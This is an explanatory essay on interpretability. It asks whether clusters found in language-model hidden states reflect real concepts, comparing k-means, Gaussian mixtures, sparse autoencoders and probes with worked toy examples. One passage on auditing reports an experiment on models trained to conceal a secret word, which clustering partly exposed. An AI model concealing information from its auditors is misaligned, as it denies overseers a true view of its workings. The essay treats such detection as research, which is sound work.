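# Are clusters found in a neural network's activations real concepts or artifacts of the method?

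## Hidden states, clusters and what it would mean for a cluster to be real

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and one way to study those numbers is clustering. Researchers record the numbers for many inputs, use an algorithm to sort the records into groups of similar ones, and look at what the members of each group have in common. The groups often look like concepts, but researchers disagree about how far to trust that appearance, because a clustering algorithm returns groups from almost any data.

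In one run, a clustering algorithm sorted the internal records of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, into 2,048 groups. One group holds occurrences of the word "in" within medical text, and related groups hold "in" after a verb and "in" at the start of a sentence. We can't tell from the medical group alone whether Qwen has a category for the medical "in" or the algorithm created the division. Nobody gave the algorithm any information about medicine or grammar, so the distinction may come from Qwen. But the algorithm returns 2,048 groups whatever the data look like, and "in" is so common in English that its occurrences were likely to be divided somewhere. Medical text is easy to separate from the rest because it has its own vocabulary.

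### Hidden states and how researchers collect them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token position. That vector is called the token's hidden state at that layer, or its "activation" in many papers.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually record hidden states from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding (the vector for the token alone) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A hidden state from the middle of the model can therefore carry both the word's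 identity and a good deal of information about its context, so the word "in" can have similar but different vectors in a cardiology abstract and a novel.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Its coordinate axes are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Methods for finding concepts therefore mostly use distances and directions, which remain meaningful after a rotation, rather than single coordinates.

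To build a dataset of hidden states, a researcher chooses a model, a layer, a set of token positions and a corpus of text. The Qwen run used layer 20 and every position except the first in 50,000 documents, which gave nearly 25 million vectors. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) collected 100 million vectors for each of their models from The Pile, a large public text collection, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way up Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, over each sentence it wrote while reasoning about a grid puzzle, which gave one vector of 2,880 numbers per sentence.

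These choices limit what any algorithm can find. Activations averaged over sentences are unlikely to produce a cluster for the word "in", and a corpus without medical text cannot produce a medical cluster. Researchers usually also transform the vectors. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) subtracts a common centre before comparing angles, because residual-stream vectors share a large offset that otherwise makes the angles between nearly all of them small.

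The choice of layer matters for the "in" group. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports, for each token, what share of its nearest neighbours are occurrences of the same word. The share is close to 1 in early and middle layers. In the final layers it falls to around 0.2 to 0.4 for the most varied text, still far above what would be expected without any grouping. A group made up of "in" is therefore the normal result in much of the network. Shafran and colleagues also found regions devoted to "in" in varying contexts, using a different algorithm and different models, so the word-level group is unlikely to be a quirk of the Qwen run. The subdivision into medical and other uses remains doubtful.

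### Searching with and without labels

Three families of methods recur in this literature. One of them, clustering, divides hidden states into groups whose members lie close together or probably came from the same distribution. Researchers often represent each group by its centroid, the mean of its members.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with its strength on a given input, is an SAE feature. An SAE might represent the medical "in" as an "in" feature plus a medicine feature, with no separate category for it.

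A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a chosen property from hidden states. A probe could identify whether a token comes from medical text, but only because someone chose that property and supplied the labels.

Clustering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are unsupervised methods. Rumbelow defines unsupervised feature discovery as the search for recurring structure in hidden states without specifying beforehand what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a defence of SAEs, distinguish concepts that are inputs to a task from concepts that are its outputs. The concept is an input when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when the researcher asks which concepts predict a headline's popularity. An "unknown" concept in this usage is one the researcher could not have named as the answer in advance,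 though it may be familiar once found.

Unsupervised does not mean free of human decisions. Someone still picks the distance measure and, in most methods, the number of groups, K.

### Five senses of "real"

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone clustered language model activations. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) observes that statistics has no agreed definition of a cluster and that most clustering methods "implicitly define their own truth". For example, k-means finds the best clusters if "best" means what k-means optimises. Hennig separates realist aims, where the researcher wants to discover structure that exists regardless of anyone's wishes, from constructive aims, where the researcher wants a practical way to divide up the data. Someone who needs to browse 25 million tokens can use the Qwen groups constructively without claiming anything about Qwen. Saying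 that the model has a category for the medical "in" is a realist claim, which can mean at least five things.

1. The cluster is *separated*: its members form a dense region with emptier space around it. Few hidden states would then lie halfway between the medical "in" and the ordinary one.
2. The cluster is *stable*: much the same group comes back when the researcher reruns the procedure with other random starting values or another data order, or moderately changes a setting such as K.
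3. The cluster is *readable*: people, or a language model standing in for them, can say what its members share.
4. The cluster *matches a label*: it coincides with a concept that somebody annotated independently, such as a tag for clinical documents.
5. The model *uses* the cluster: its computation depends on the distinction, so that a suitable change to a hidden state changes the output in the way the description of the cluster predicts.

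Hennig lists thirteen properties that a researcher might want from clusters, including separation, stability and agreement with an outside grouping. Readability is loosely related to another property on the list, that a few variables should be enough to describe a cluster. Nothing on the list corresponds to use by a model, because the list also has to suit data such as survey answers, which are not part of a computation. A model computes its output from its hidden states, so researchers can change those states while it runs and see how the output changes, a test that most cluster analysis lacks. They call this kind of change steering. Shafran and colleagues, for example, moved hidden states towards the centroid of a region for the word "National" and found that the model then favoured continuations such as "Museum", "Institute" and "Championship".

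In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store features, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the hidden state contains information about the feature. The next three are that a specified decoder can read the feature's value accurately, that a method recovers its actual direction, and that a reconstruction can replace the hidden state without disturbing the model. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route, and the sixth is that the account predicts behaviour that nobody used to build it. Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that each level implies the ones below it. Human readability is not one of the six levels, and they note that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

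### Passing one test and failing another

Hennig gives an example in which labelled groups may not form separate clusters. Male and female are meaningful categories of people, but men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may not differ significantly, let alone form two separate clouds of points. A clustering that misses the distinction has not necessarily failed, and the distinction is still real even though it doesn't show up in those data.

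Dense groups can also fail to match content. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models produce two main clusters of ideas when asked for a metaphor about time. The data are the models' answers, not their hidden states, but the same reasoning applies to both. Every clustering method in the re-analysis chose more than two clusters. The re-analysis then used a language model to read 750 answers and record what each one compared time to. This gave one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones, which doesn't fit the original two clusters or any simple reading of density peaks as ideas.

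Okcu and colleagues got mixed results from the hidden states of their puzzle-solving model. They used k-means to sort a sample of 25,000 reasoning sentences into 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and may leave points out, rejected 77.1% of the sentences as noise, which gives little support for separate clusters. The k-means clusters also matched poorly with labels for the reasoning step in each sentence, such as reading the grid or working out a move. They scored 0.131 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groupings. Part of that disagreement may come from errors in the labels, which gpt-oss-20b itself assigned. A comparison with 152 hand-labelled sentences put the labels' precision at 0.91 for one category but only 0.32 for another.

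Although the clusters lack clear gaps and match none of the labels well, they relate in some way to how the model settles on a move. Okcu and colleagues found the point in each reasoning trace after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. One cluster accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at comparable positions in the same traces. Another became 12.8 percentage points more common afterwards. Okcu and colleagues drew a cautious conclusion and referred to the clusters by number in their analysis instead of naming them.

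This is still a correlation, which does not show that the model uses the information. In a separate experiment in the same study, a readout from the hidden states of the last few reasoning tokens predicted fairly well how decided the model was. Okcu and colleagues then added a direction associated with a particular move to those hidden states. The model switched to the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they added a random direction of the same size. When they replaced the entire stretch of hidden states with one from another decision, 20.8% of cases switched as intended. They conclude that their edits could not reliably control the move, but not that the model does not use the information.

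Readability is the easiest test to apply, but it can mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores for features do not separate trained transformers from randomly initialised ones. A random network has learned nothing, so any pattern that people recognise in it must come from the text, the architecture or the method. *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a review of several failed attempts at explanation, lists geometric clustering among the structural effects that researchers can mistake for semantic understanding when they omit controls.

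Papers sometimes switch between senses of "real" without saying so. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) selects SAE features by testing them against labelled data for a task, using a statistical procedure that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a limit. It describes the selected features as computationally relevant, but a feature can predict the label without the model relying on it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the features match the labels than that the model uses them.

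The answer can also differ between clusters from a single run. Rumbelow clustered Gemma-2-2B's hidden states five times, with the text in a different order each time. The 20% of clusters that scored best on a combination of size and tightness reappeared in recognisable form, while the 20% that scored worst did so much less faithfully.

### Why the distinction matters to auditors

People who audit a model for hidden flaws often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues give examples of such questions: how a model stereotypes demographic groups, what a hiring tool bases its decisions on, and which undesirable behaviours a model has. A probe has to be trained on labels for a concept the auditor has already chosen. An unsupervised method can find candidate concepts, but the auditor then has no labels to check them against.

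One of Rumbelow's experiments imitates such an audit. It used 21 models trained to conceal a secret word. In 19 of them, her clustering method found regions that were absent from the original model and whose associated words related to the secret. Rumbelow could recognise these regions because she knew each secret. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to pick them out from all the regions the method returned.

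Peng and colleagues have a partial answer. Once a search finds a concept, the researcher can annotate texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without using the SAE again. This works well for a claim about text, such as that headlines expressing surprise attract more clicks. A claim about the model itself, such as that Qwen treats the medical "in" as a separate category, also requires reruns to show that the group is stable and interventions to show that the model uses it.

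## How k-means, Gaussian mixtures, sparse autoencoders and probes treat the same data

All of these methods start from the same table of numbers, with one row for each recorded hidden state and one column for each dimension. They differ in how they describe a row. We can work out the differences by hand using four invented hidden states with two coordinates each.

The example follows Rumbelow, who imagines the hidden state at a colour word as a weighted sum in which the colour has a large weight and the language of the sentence a smaller one. Here, the first coordinate represents colour, with +3 for red and −3 for blue, and the second represents language, with +1 for French and −1 for English. The four combinations, (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), are equally common.

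The mean of the four points is (0, 0), and each point lies at a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10 from it. Colour contributes 9 of those 10 units and language contributes 1. A method that reconstructs only the colour of each point therefore explains 90% of the variance.

### K-means

K-means looks for K centroids, μ₁ to μ_K, that make the total squared distance from each hidden state to its nearest centroid as small as possible:

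minimise Σₓ minₖ ‖x − μₖ‖²

The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, begins with K starting centroids and repeats two steps until the assignments stop changing:

1. Assign every hidden state to its nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the mean of the hidden states assigned to it.

Neither step of k-means can raise the total squared distance. The first assigns each point to its nearest centre, and the second moves each centre to the mean of its group, which is the position with the lowest total squared distance to the group's members. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), a survey of related methods for images, describes k-means as an alternating minimisation. The procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor solution because it only considers small changes to the current one.

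The final centroids divide the whole space into Voronoi cells. Each cell contains the points closer to its centroid than to any other, and the borders between cells are flat. Every new hidden state therefore falls into a cell, even if it is far from all the centroids.

With K = 2, the best solution splits the four points by colour, with centroids at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). This explains 90% of the variance but loses the language distinction, because each cluster contains one French and one English point and its centroid has a language coordinate of zero.

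The algorithm does not always find this solution. If it starts from two of the four points, chosen at random, four of the six pairs lead to the split by colour. The other two pairs are points of the same colour, such as (3, 1) and (3, −1), and they lead to a split by language with centroids at (0, 1) and (0, −1). That split explains only 10% of the variance, but the algorithm stops there because every point is already in the cluster of its nearest centroid. The standard remedy is to run k-means from several starts and keep the run with the lowest total.

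Extra starts do not settle the matter for K = 3, because two solutions tie for best, each explaining 95% of the variance. One splits the red points by language and keeps the blue points together, and the other does the reverse. A researcher who saw only the first might conclude that the network distinguishes languages for red words but not for blue words, even though language works the same way for both colours in the data.

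With K = 4, every point is its own cluster and the clustering explains 100% of the variance. The clusters now separate the languages as well as the colours, but they mean "red and French", "red and English", "blue and French" and "blue and English", and none means "French" alone. The two French centroids have the same second coordinate, so a researcher could find language as a separate feature in the centroid positions, but a list of cluster labels wouldn't include it.

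### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the density of hidden states as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of component k, the share of the data that it accounts for, and μₖ is its mean. The covariance matrix Cₖ determines how far the component extends in each direction and how it is tilted. Given a hidden state x, Bayes' rule turns these densities into the probability that x belongs to component k:

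p(k | x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

A hidden state halfway between two components can therefore belong partly to both, whereas k-means would put it wholly in one cluster.

Fitting the mixture means choosing the weights, means and covariances that make the observed data as probable as possible. The classical method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between two steps, much as k-means does. The expectation step computes each hidden state's membership probabilities under the current parameters. The maximisation step re-estimates each component from all the data, weighting each hidden state by its membership probability. Like Lloyd's algorithm, EM reaches a local optimum that depends on the starting parameters. Researchers can also minimise the negative logarithm of p(x) by gradient descent on small batches of data, as Shafran and colleagues did. This avoids a full pass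 over 100 million vectors for each update.

The resemblance to k-means becomes exact in a limiting case. Suppose that all components have the same weight and the same spherical covariance σ²I, so that each one is a round cloud with a spread of σ in every direction. Everything except the distances then cancels from Bayes' rule:

p(k | x) = exp(−‖x − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The point (3, 1) is at squared distance 1 from a red centroid at (3, 0) and 37 from a blue centroid at (−3, 0). In a Gaussian mixture with σ = 3, the point belongs to the red component with probability 0.88. With σ = 1, the probability that it belongs to the blue component is about one in 66 million. As σ shrinks towards zero, each point is assigned entirely to its nearest centroid, as in the assignment step of k-means. The weighted mean in EM then becomes the ordinary mean of a cluster's members.

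*Revisiting k-means* (2011) derives new clustering algorithms from this limit. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) states the limit for mixtures with equal weights and a common spherical covariance. In that case, the gradually hardening assignments are EM steps for the mixture.

Gaussian mixtures can reduce to k-means without the shrinking. Lücke and Forster (2017), in *k-means as a variational EM approximation of Gaussian mixture models*, keep round components of ordinary width and allow each data point to belong only to its closest component. This restricted form of EM is exactly Lloyd's algorithm. The derivation makes it easier to see that k-means assumes round clusters of equal width. If the hidden states for the word "in" formed one long, thin cloud, k-means could lower its total squared distance by cutting the cloud into pieces, while a mixture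 with flexible covariances could cover it with a single component.

That flexibility causes a problem even in two dimensions. Suppose a component with a free covariance covers the two red points. They have the same colour coordinate, so the component can become ever thinner in that direction, and its density at the two points grows without limit. Software normally prevents this by setting a minimum variance. The problem is much worse for hidden states, which have many more dimensions.

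### Mixtures of factor analyzers

A hidden state in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. The full covariance matrix of one mixture component is symmetric, so it has 2,304 × 2,305 / 2 = 2,655,360 distinct entries. A mixture with 8,000 components would need about 21 billion of them, several times the number of parameters in Gemma-2-2B. Data would also be scarce, because 100 million hidden states spread over 32,000 components average about 3,000 each. Any component with fewer than 2,305 members would have directions in which its members do not vary.

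A spherical covariance needs only one number but says nothing about a cluster's shape. The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a compromise. It assumes that the members of component k differ from one another mainly along a few directions:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The vector z contains a small number R of hidden factors, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The matrix Wₖ converts the factors into displacements from the mean, and researchers call its entries loadings. The last term, ε, is independent noise in each coordinate, with a diagonal covariance matrix Ψ. Together these give the component a covariance of

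Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

Shafran and colleagues used R = 10 for their large models. At that setting, a component in Gemma-2-2B has 23,040 loadings, less than 1% of the number of entries in a full covariance matrix.

Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2012), in *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, fit MFA to images and speech by EM before it was used on language models. For each data point, their expectation step computes its membership in each component and the likely values of the factors within that component. Shafran and colleagues instead used gradient descent. They took the starting means from a k-means run on 4 million hidden states, gave all components equal weights, filled the loadings with random numbers and let all components share one noise matrix. They started with k-means because fully random starts often ended in worse solutions.

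The individual columns of Wₖ have no fixed meaning, because rotating them among themselves leaves WₖWₖᵀ unchanged. The data determine the subspace that the columns span but not the axes within it. Tang and colleagues observe that membership probabilities tend to concentrate on one component in high-dimensional spaces, so in practice MFA describes a hidden state by one region and ten coordinates within it.

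An MFA with two components and one factor each can recover both the colour and the language of the four points. It puts the centroids at (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and uses each component's factor for language, so (3, 1) becomes "red region, offset +1". Using language for the regions and colour for the offsets would reconstruct the points equally well, but the components would be more spread out, which lowers the likelihood.

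There is still no single language variable. Each region has its own loading, whose sign is arbitrary, so French may be +1 in the red region and −1 in the blue one. In *SplInterp*, a mathematical study of sparse autoencoders, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) note more generally that the first local coordinate in one region need not be related to the first in another.

### Exemplar partitioning

K-means and Gaussian mixtures need the number of clusters in advance and usually many passes over the data. Rumbelow's method, exemplar partitioning (EP), uses a distance threshold instead and makes one pass over the data. It represents each region by an exemplar, a hidden state that the network actually produced.

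1. Draw a calibration sample and compute a centre μ, which points in the sample's average direction.
2. Subtract μ from each hidden state a and scale the result to length one: φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖.
3. Measure the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle, between pairs of vectors in the sample. Set the threshold at a chosen percentile of these distances.
4. Read the hidden states in order. If one lies within the threshold of its nearest exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar.
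5. Stop when a whole batch, 16,384 vectors in Rumbelow's general-purpose runs, produces no new exemplar.

A lower percentile gives more and tighter regions. Rumbelow keeps the exemplars fixed because, in her trials with moving averages, regions drifted towards the overall mean and took in most of the data. EP stores the mean of each region's members for later use but does not use it to build the regions.

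The four points are already centred and all have the same length, so only their angles matter. The two red points have a cosine of 0.8, which is a distance of 0.2, and points of different colours are at least 1.8 apart. A threshold between 0.2 and 1.8 produces the two colour regions, and one below 0.2 gives each of the four combinations its own region. No threshold produces three regions, so EP avoids the lopsided solutions of K = 3. But its results depend on the order in which the points arrive. If (3, 1) arrives before (3, −1), a French example represents the red region.

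Rumbelow ran a similar test on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that named two colours, such as "40 (blue) red". Coarse thresholds gave one region for each final colour, and finer thresholds gave regions for pairs of colours. However, EP did not isolate the colour in brackets.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE describes a hidden state by a list of features with strengths instead of by membership in a region. Its encoder computes the strengths z, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

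z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, usually scaled to length one. The function σ sets many of the strengths to exactly zero. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The dictionary usually has more directions than the hidden state has dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 512-dimensional activations from a small transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They motivate the large dictionaries by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and relying on only a few being active at a time. But a vector has infinitely many decompositions into a surplus of directions, so training needs a reason to prefer one. Sparsity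 supplies it, most simply as a penalty in the loss:

minimise Σₓ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the strengths. Instead of using this penalty, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five designs, including ReLU with an L1 penalty and TopK. Of the other three, BatchTopK also keeps only the largest strengths, HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE for several levels of sparsity at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

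The encoder uses a single layer of weights to approximate the sparsest exact code for a given dictionary. Finding that code is computationally hard, and slower algorithms can get closer to it. Bricken and colleagues chose the single layer because it can handle billions of data points. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access.

A sparse autoencoder for the four points could use a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for French and (0, −1) for English. An encoder with the same directions computes 3, −3, 1 and −1 for the point (3, 1). ReLU turns these into 3, 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). Two active features rebuild each of the four points exactly, and "French" now has its own feature, which takes the same value for red and blue words.

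However, training may not find this dictionary. The L1 penalty lowers every active strength by λ/2, because lowering it further would increase the error more than it reduced the penalty. When λ reaches 2, the language features fall to zero and the colour features remain at strength 2. A TopK SAE that has these directions but allows only one active feature also loses language. Too much sparsity therefore hides the weaker attribute, as K = 2 does.

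A different dictionary, with one direction for each combination of colour and language, also rebuilds the points perfectly. Its four directions point at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so each point uses only one of them, at strength √10, or about 3.16. In the colour-and-language dictionary, the strengths for each point add up to 4. With a small L1 penalty, the dictionary of combinations therefore has the lower loss, and it divides the data in the same way as k-means with K = 4.

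This result depends on the size of the example. Two attributes with two values each have four signed directions and four combinations, so a dictionary of four features has room for either set. Ten such attributes have 20 signed directions but 1,024 combinations. A dictionary of a few dozen features could rebuild that data only by treating the attributes separately, though a very large dictionary would still have room for the combinations.

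### From one active item to many

K-means and sparse autoencoders are both forms of dictionary learning, which represents each data vector as a combination of a few items from a learned list. The reconstruction is x̂ = Dz, where the columns of D are the items and z holds the amount of each. For k-means, the columns are the centroids, and z contains a single 1 with zeros everywhere else. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes this as an extreme case of dictionary learning.

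Budd and colleagues show that an SAE's loss becomes the k-means objective, term by term, when they drop the sparsity penalty and replace the encoder with one that outputs only which region a hidden state falls in.

The k-means code can be turned into an SAE's code in two steps. The first lets the single active item have any positive strength, so each item becomes a direction and can represent hidden states of different lengths. EP can also work this way. In one of her tests, Rumbelow rebuilt each hidden state from the direction of its nearest exemplar, scaled to fit. The second step allows several items to be active at once.

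*MAD-Bayes* (Broderick, Kulis and Jordan, 2012) takes a similar step, starting from a probabilistic model in which a data point may belong to several groups or to none. It applies to this model the same small-variance limit that connects Gaussian mixtures with k-means. The resulting objective is much like that of k-means but doesn't require every point to belong to exactly one group.

K-means produces the sparsest possible code, and *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces* (2010) notes that this makes it less able to approximate the data. A choice among 2,048 clusters, as in the Qwen run, carries at most 11 bits. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs have 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, which allows more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets of active features, even ignoring how strongly each feature is active.

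Each of those sets corresponds to a region of the space, so an SAE partitions hidden states too. Budd and colleagues prove that the regions of a TopK SAE form a power diagram, a version of the Voronoi diagram in which each centre has a weight that shifts its borders. Within a region, the SAE acts as a fixed linear map plus a constant. The main difference from k-means is that regions can share directions. In the colour-and-language dictionary, the region where "red" and "French" are active shares one direction with the region where "red" and "English" are active, whereas four separate k-means clusters have no such link.

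Sharing reduces accuracy. Budd and colleagues also work out the most accurate autoencoder that uses a different linear map in each region. It combines clusters like those of k-means with local principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest spread within each cluster. MFA is a similar method. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in the plane, their SAEs had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one local direction per cluster. This ranking may not hold when the models differ in size. For instance, at layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the large SAE that Shafran and colleagues tested had lower error than any of their rank-10 MFAs.

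### Linear probes

A linear probe does not try to rebuild the hidden state. From labels of y = 1 where a property is present and y = 0 where it is absent, it learns a direction w and an offset b:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The probe is an ordinary logistic regression on hidden states. Training minimises −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that is large when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. Difference in means, or DiffMean, is a simpler alternative that needs no optimisation. Its direction is the average hidden state of the examples with the property minus the average of those without it.

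In the four-point example, a probe for language with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 is right every time, although language accounts for only 10% of the variance. How much variance an attribute accounts for matters little to a probe as long as the labels single it out. If the probe received only the cluster number from the K = 2 solution, it could do no better than chance, because each cluster contains both languages equally. Peng and colleagues likewise argue that SAEs are weak at detecting known concepts because an SAE's description of a hidden state contains less information than the hidden state itself.

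A probe trained on labels can pick up the wrong property when that property is correlated with the labels. Suppose that three quarters of the French examples are red words and three quarters of the English examples are blue. The average French hidden state is then (1.5, 1) and the average English one is (−1.5, −1), so DiffMean returns the direction (3, 2), which is mostly colour. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, it classifies every red word as French and every blue word as English, and is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights would still find the language axis, because the blue French words and red English words rule out colour. If every French example were red and every English one blue, the labels would fit colour and language equally well.

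### What form each method expects a concept to take

Every method can describe the point (3, 1), but each builds the description from a different kind of unit.

| Method | Form of a concept | Description of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, K = 2 | A compact region around a centroid | Red |
| Gaussian mixture, two components | A region with an adjustable shape and graded membership | Almost certainly red |
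| MFA, two components, one factor | A region with a few directions of variation inside it | Red, offset +1 |
| EP, coarse threshold | A range of directions around an observed example | Close to the red exemplar |
| SAE, colour-and-language dictionary | A direction with a strength, which can combine with others | Red 3, French 1 |
| Linear probe for language | One side of a flat boundary | French |

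*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides dictionary methods into those that treat concepts as directions and those that treat them as points. With directions, a reconstruction can extend as far as the concept strengths require, whereas with points it must stay within the area they enclose. For example, a new hidden state at (6, 1) has twice the usual amount of red. The colour-and-language dictionary represents it exactly, with red at strength 6. K-means with K = 4 can only return (3, 1), and no average of its four centroids gets any closer. This loses information if the network uses the extra length to represent "more red", but only removes irrelevant variation if the length means nothing.

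Region-based methods have an advantage when a concept depends on a combination of features, neither of which predicts it alone. For example, a network might react to red French words and blue English words, but not to red English or blue French words. No straight line separates (3, 1) and (−3, −1) from (3, −1) and (−3, 1), so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four kinds correctly. The K = 4 clustering can represent the concept as two of its four clusters.

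SAE designs also differ in what they require of the data. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which each design can give every concept its own feature. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so each concept has to be linearly separable from all the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active features for each hidden state, and the region where a given feature is kept is shaped like a pyramid, so concepts have to differ in angle. They also have to occupy the same number of dimensions, because every hidden state gets the same number of active features. With k = 2, a hidden state that combines five independent attributes loses three of them.

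## The case that clusters are concepts

The case that clusters are concepts starts from training, which adjusts a language model to predict the next token well. If two contexts require the same predictions, the model can represent both with nearly the same hidden state and learn what follows only once. On this view, training pulls together inputs that require similar predictions, and the crowded regions that a clustering algorithm finds in activation space are the network's own categories.

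### The argument from prediction

At the last layer the argument is close to a proof. The model gives each token c in its vocabulary a score, the product of the final hidden state h with a weight vector w_c for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h)

If two contexts lead to the same probability for every token, their final hidden states are normally identical. The token scores in the two contexts can differ only by a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the difference between the hidden states must have the same dot product with every token's weight vector. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, and the weight vectors normally point in so many directions that only a difference of zero meets this condition.

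The proof establishes less about predictions that are similar but not identical, since two hidden states can lie far apart along a direction that barely affects the scores. It also doesn't establish that there are gaps between categories, because if predictions shade gradually into one another, the hidden states may do the same. And it doesn't apply to the middle layers, because later layers can bring together states that started far apart. For those layers, the view rests on a guess that training favours economical arrangements.

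*Deep Clustering*, a set of research notes, gives a reason to guess that clusters are concepts. One part of a network produces a hidden state for another part to use, so the state's structure should be simple by the network's own standards. The notes connect this with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same categories. Their example is a method from Facebook's AI researchers that clusters a network's responses to images, trains the network to predict each image's cluster number, and repeats. The network developed features that people could recognise, although it was trained without human labels.

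In the same notes, however, a classifier trained on the responses of an untrained image network was right 12% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Some of the grouping is there before any learning, because similar inputs tend to produce similar responses even in a random network.

*Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, a short post, makes a more practical case. It suggests taking a hidden state, finding the states closest to it, and inferring its meaning from what their inputs have in common. In a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, such groups show where the model works on the digits and where it works on the carry. The procedure assumes that nearby states have similar meanings, but it doesn't require clusters to have clear boundaries.

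### Elman's word classes

Jeffrey Elman published the classic experiment in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). His simple recurrent network read one word at a time and predicted the next. With each word it also received a copy of its previous hidden state, which served as its memory.

A program generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences from templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary was represented by a vector of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a different position for each word, so the input for "woman" was no more similar to "girl" than to "smash". The network had 150 hidden units and was trained on six passes through the 27,354-word text. The next word could not be predicted with certainty, but the network learned the probabilities fairly well, with an average cosine of 0.916 between its output and the true probabilities.

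Elman then froze the network, ran the text through it again and averaged the hidden states for each word. He grouped the 29 averages by hierarchical clustering, which in its usual form repeatedly joins the two closest groups until all of them form one tree. The tree's main branches were nouns and verbs. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns into groups that included food and breakable things.

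The network was given no labels for these classes and learned only from word order. Words that appear in similar contexts ended up together, as the argument from prediction implies. But Elman's program had used the same classes to generate the sentences. His result shows that a network can recover categories that govern its data, which is much easier than finding categories in ordinary text.

Elman also reports an objection from Tony Plate. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words. Averaging a word's hidden states over all its contexts could therefore make "dragon" resemble "lion" even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering the hidden states from individual occurrences. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and every occurrence fell on its own word's branch.

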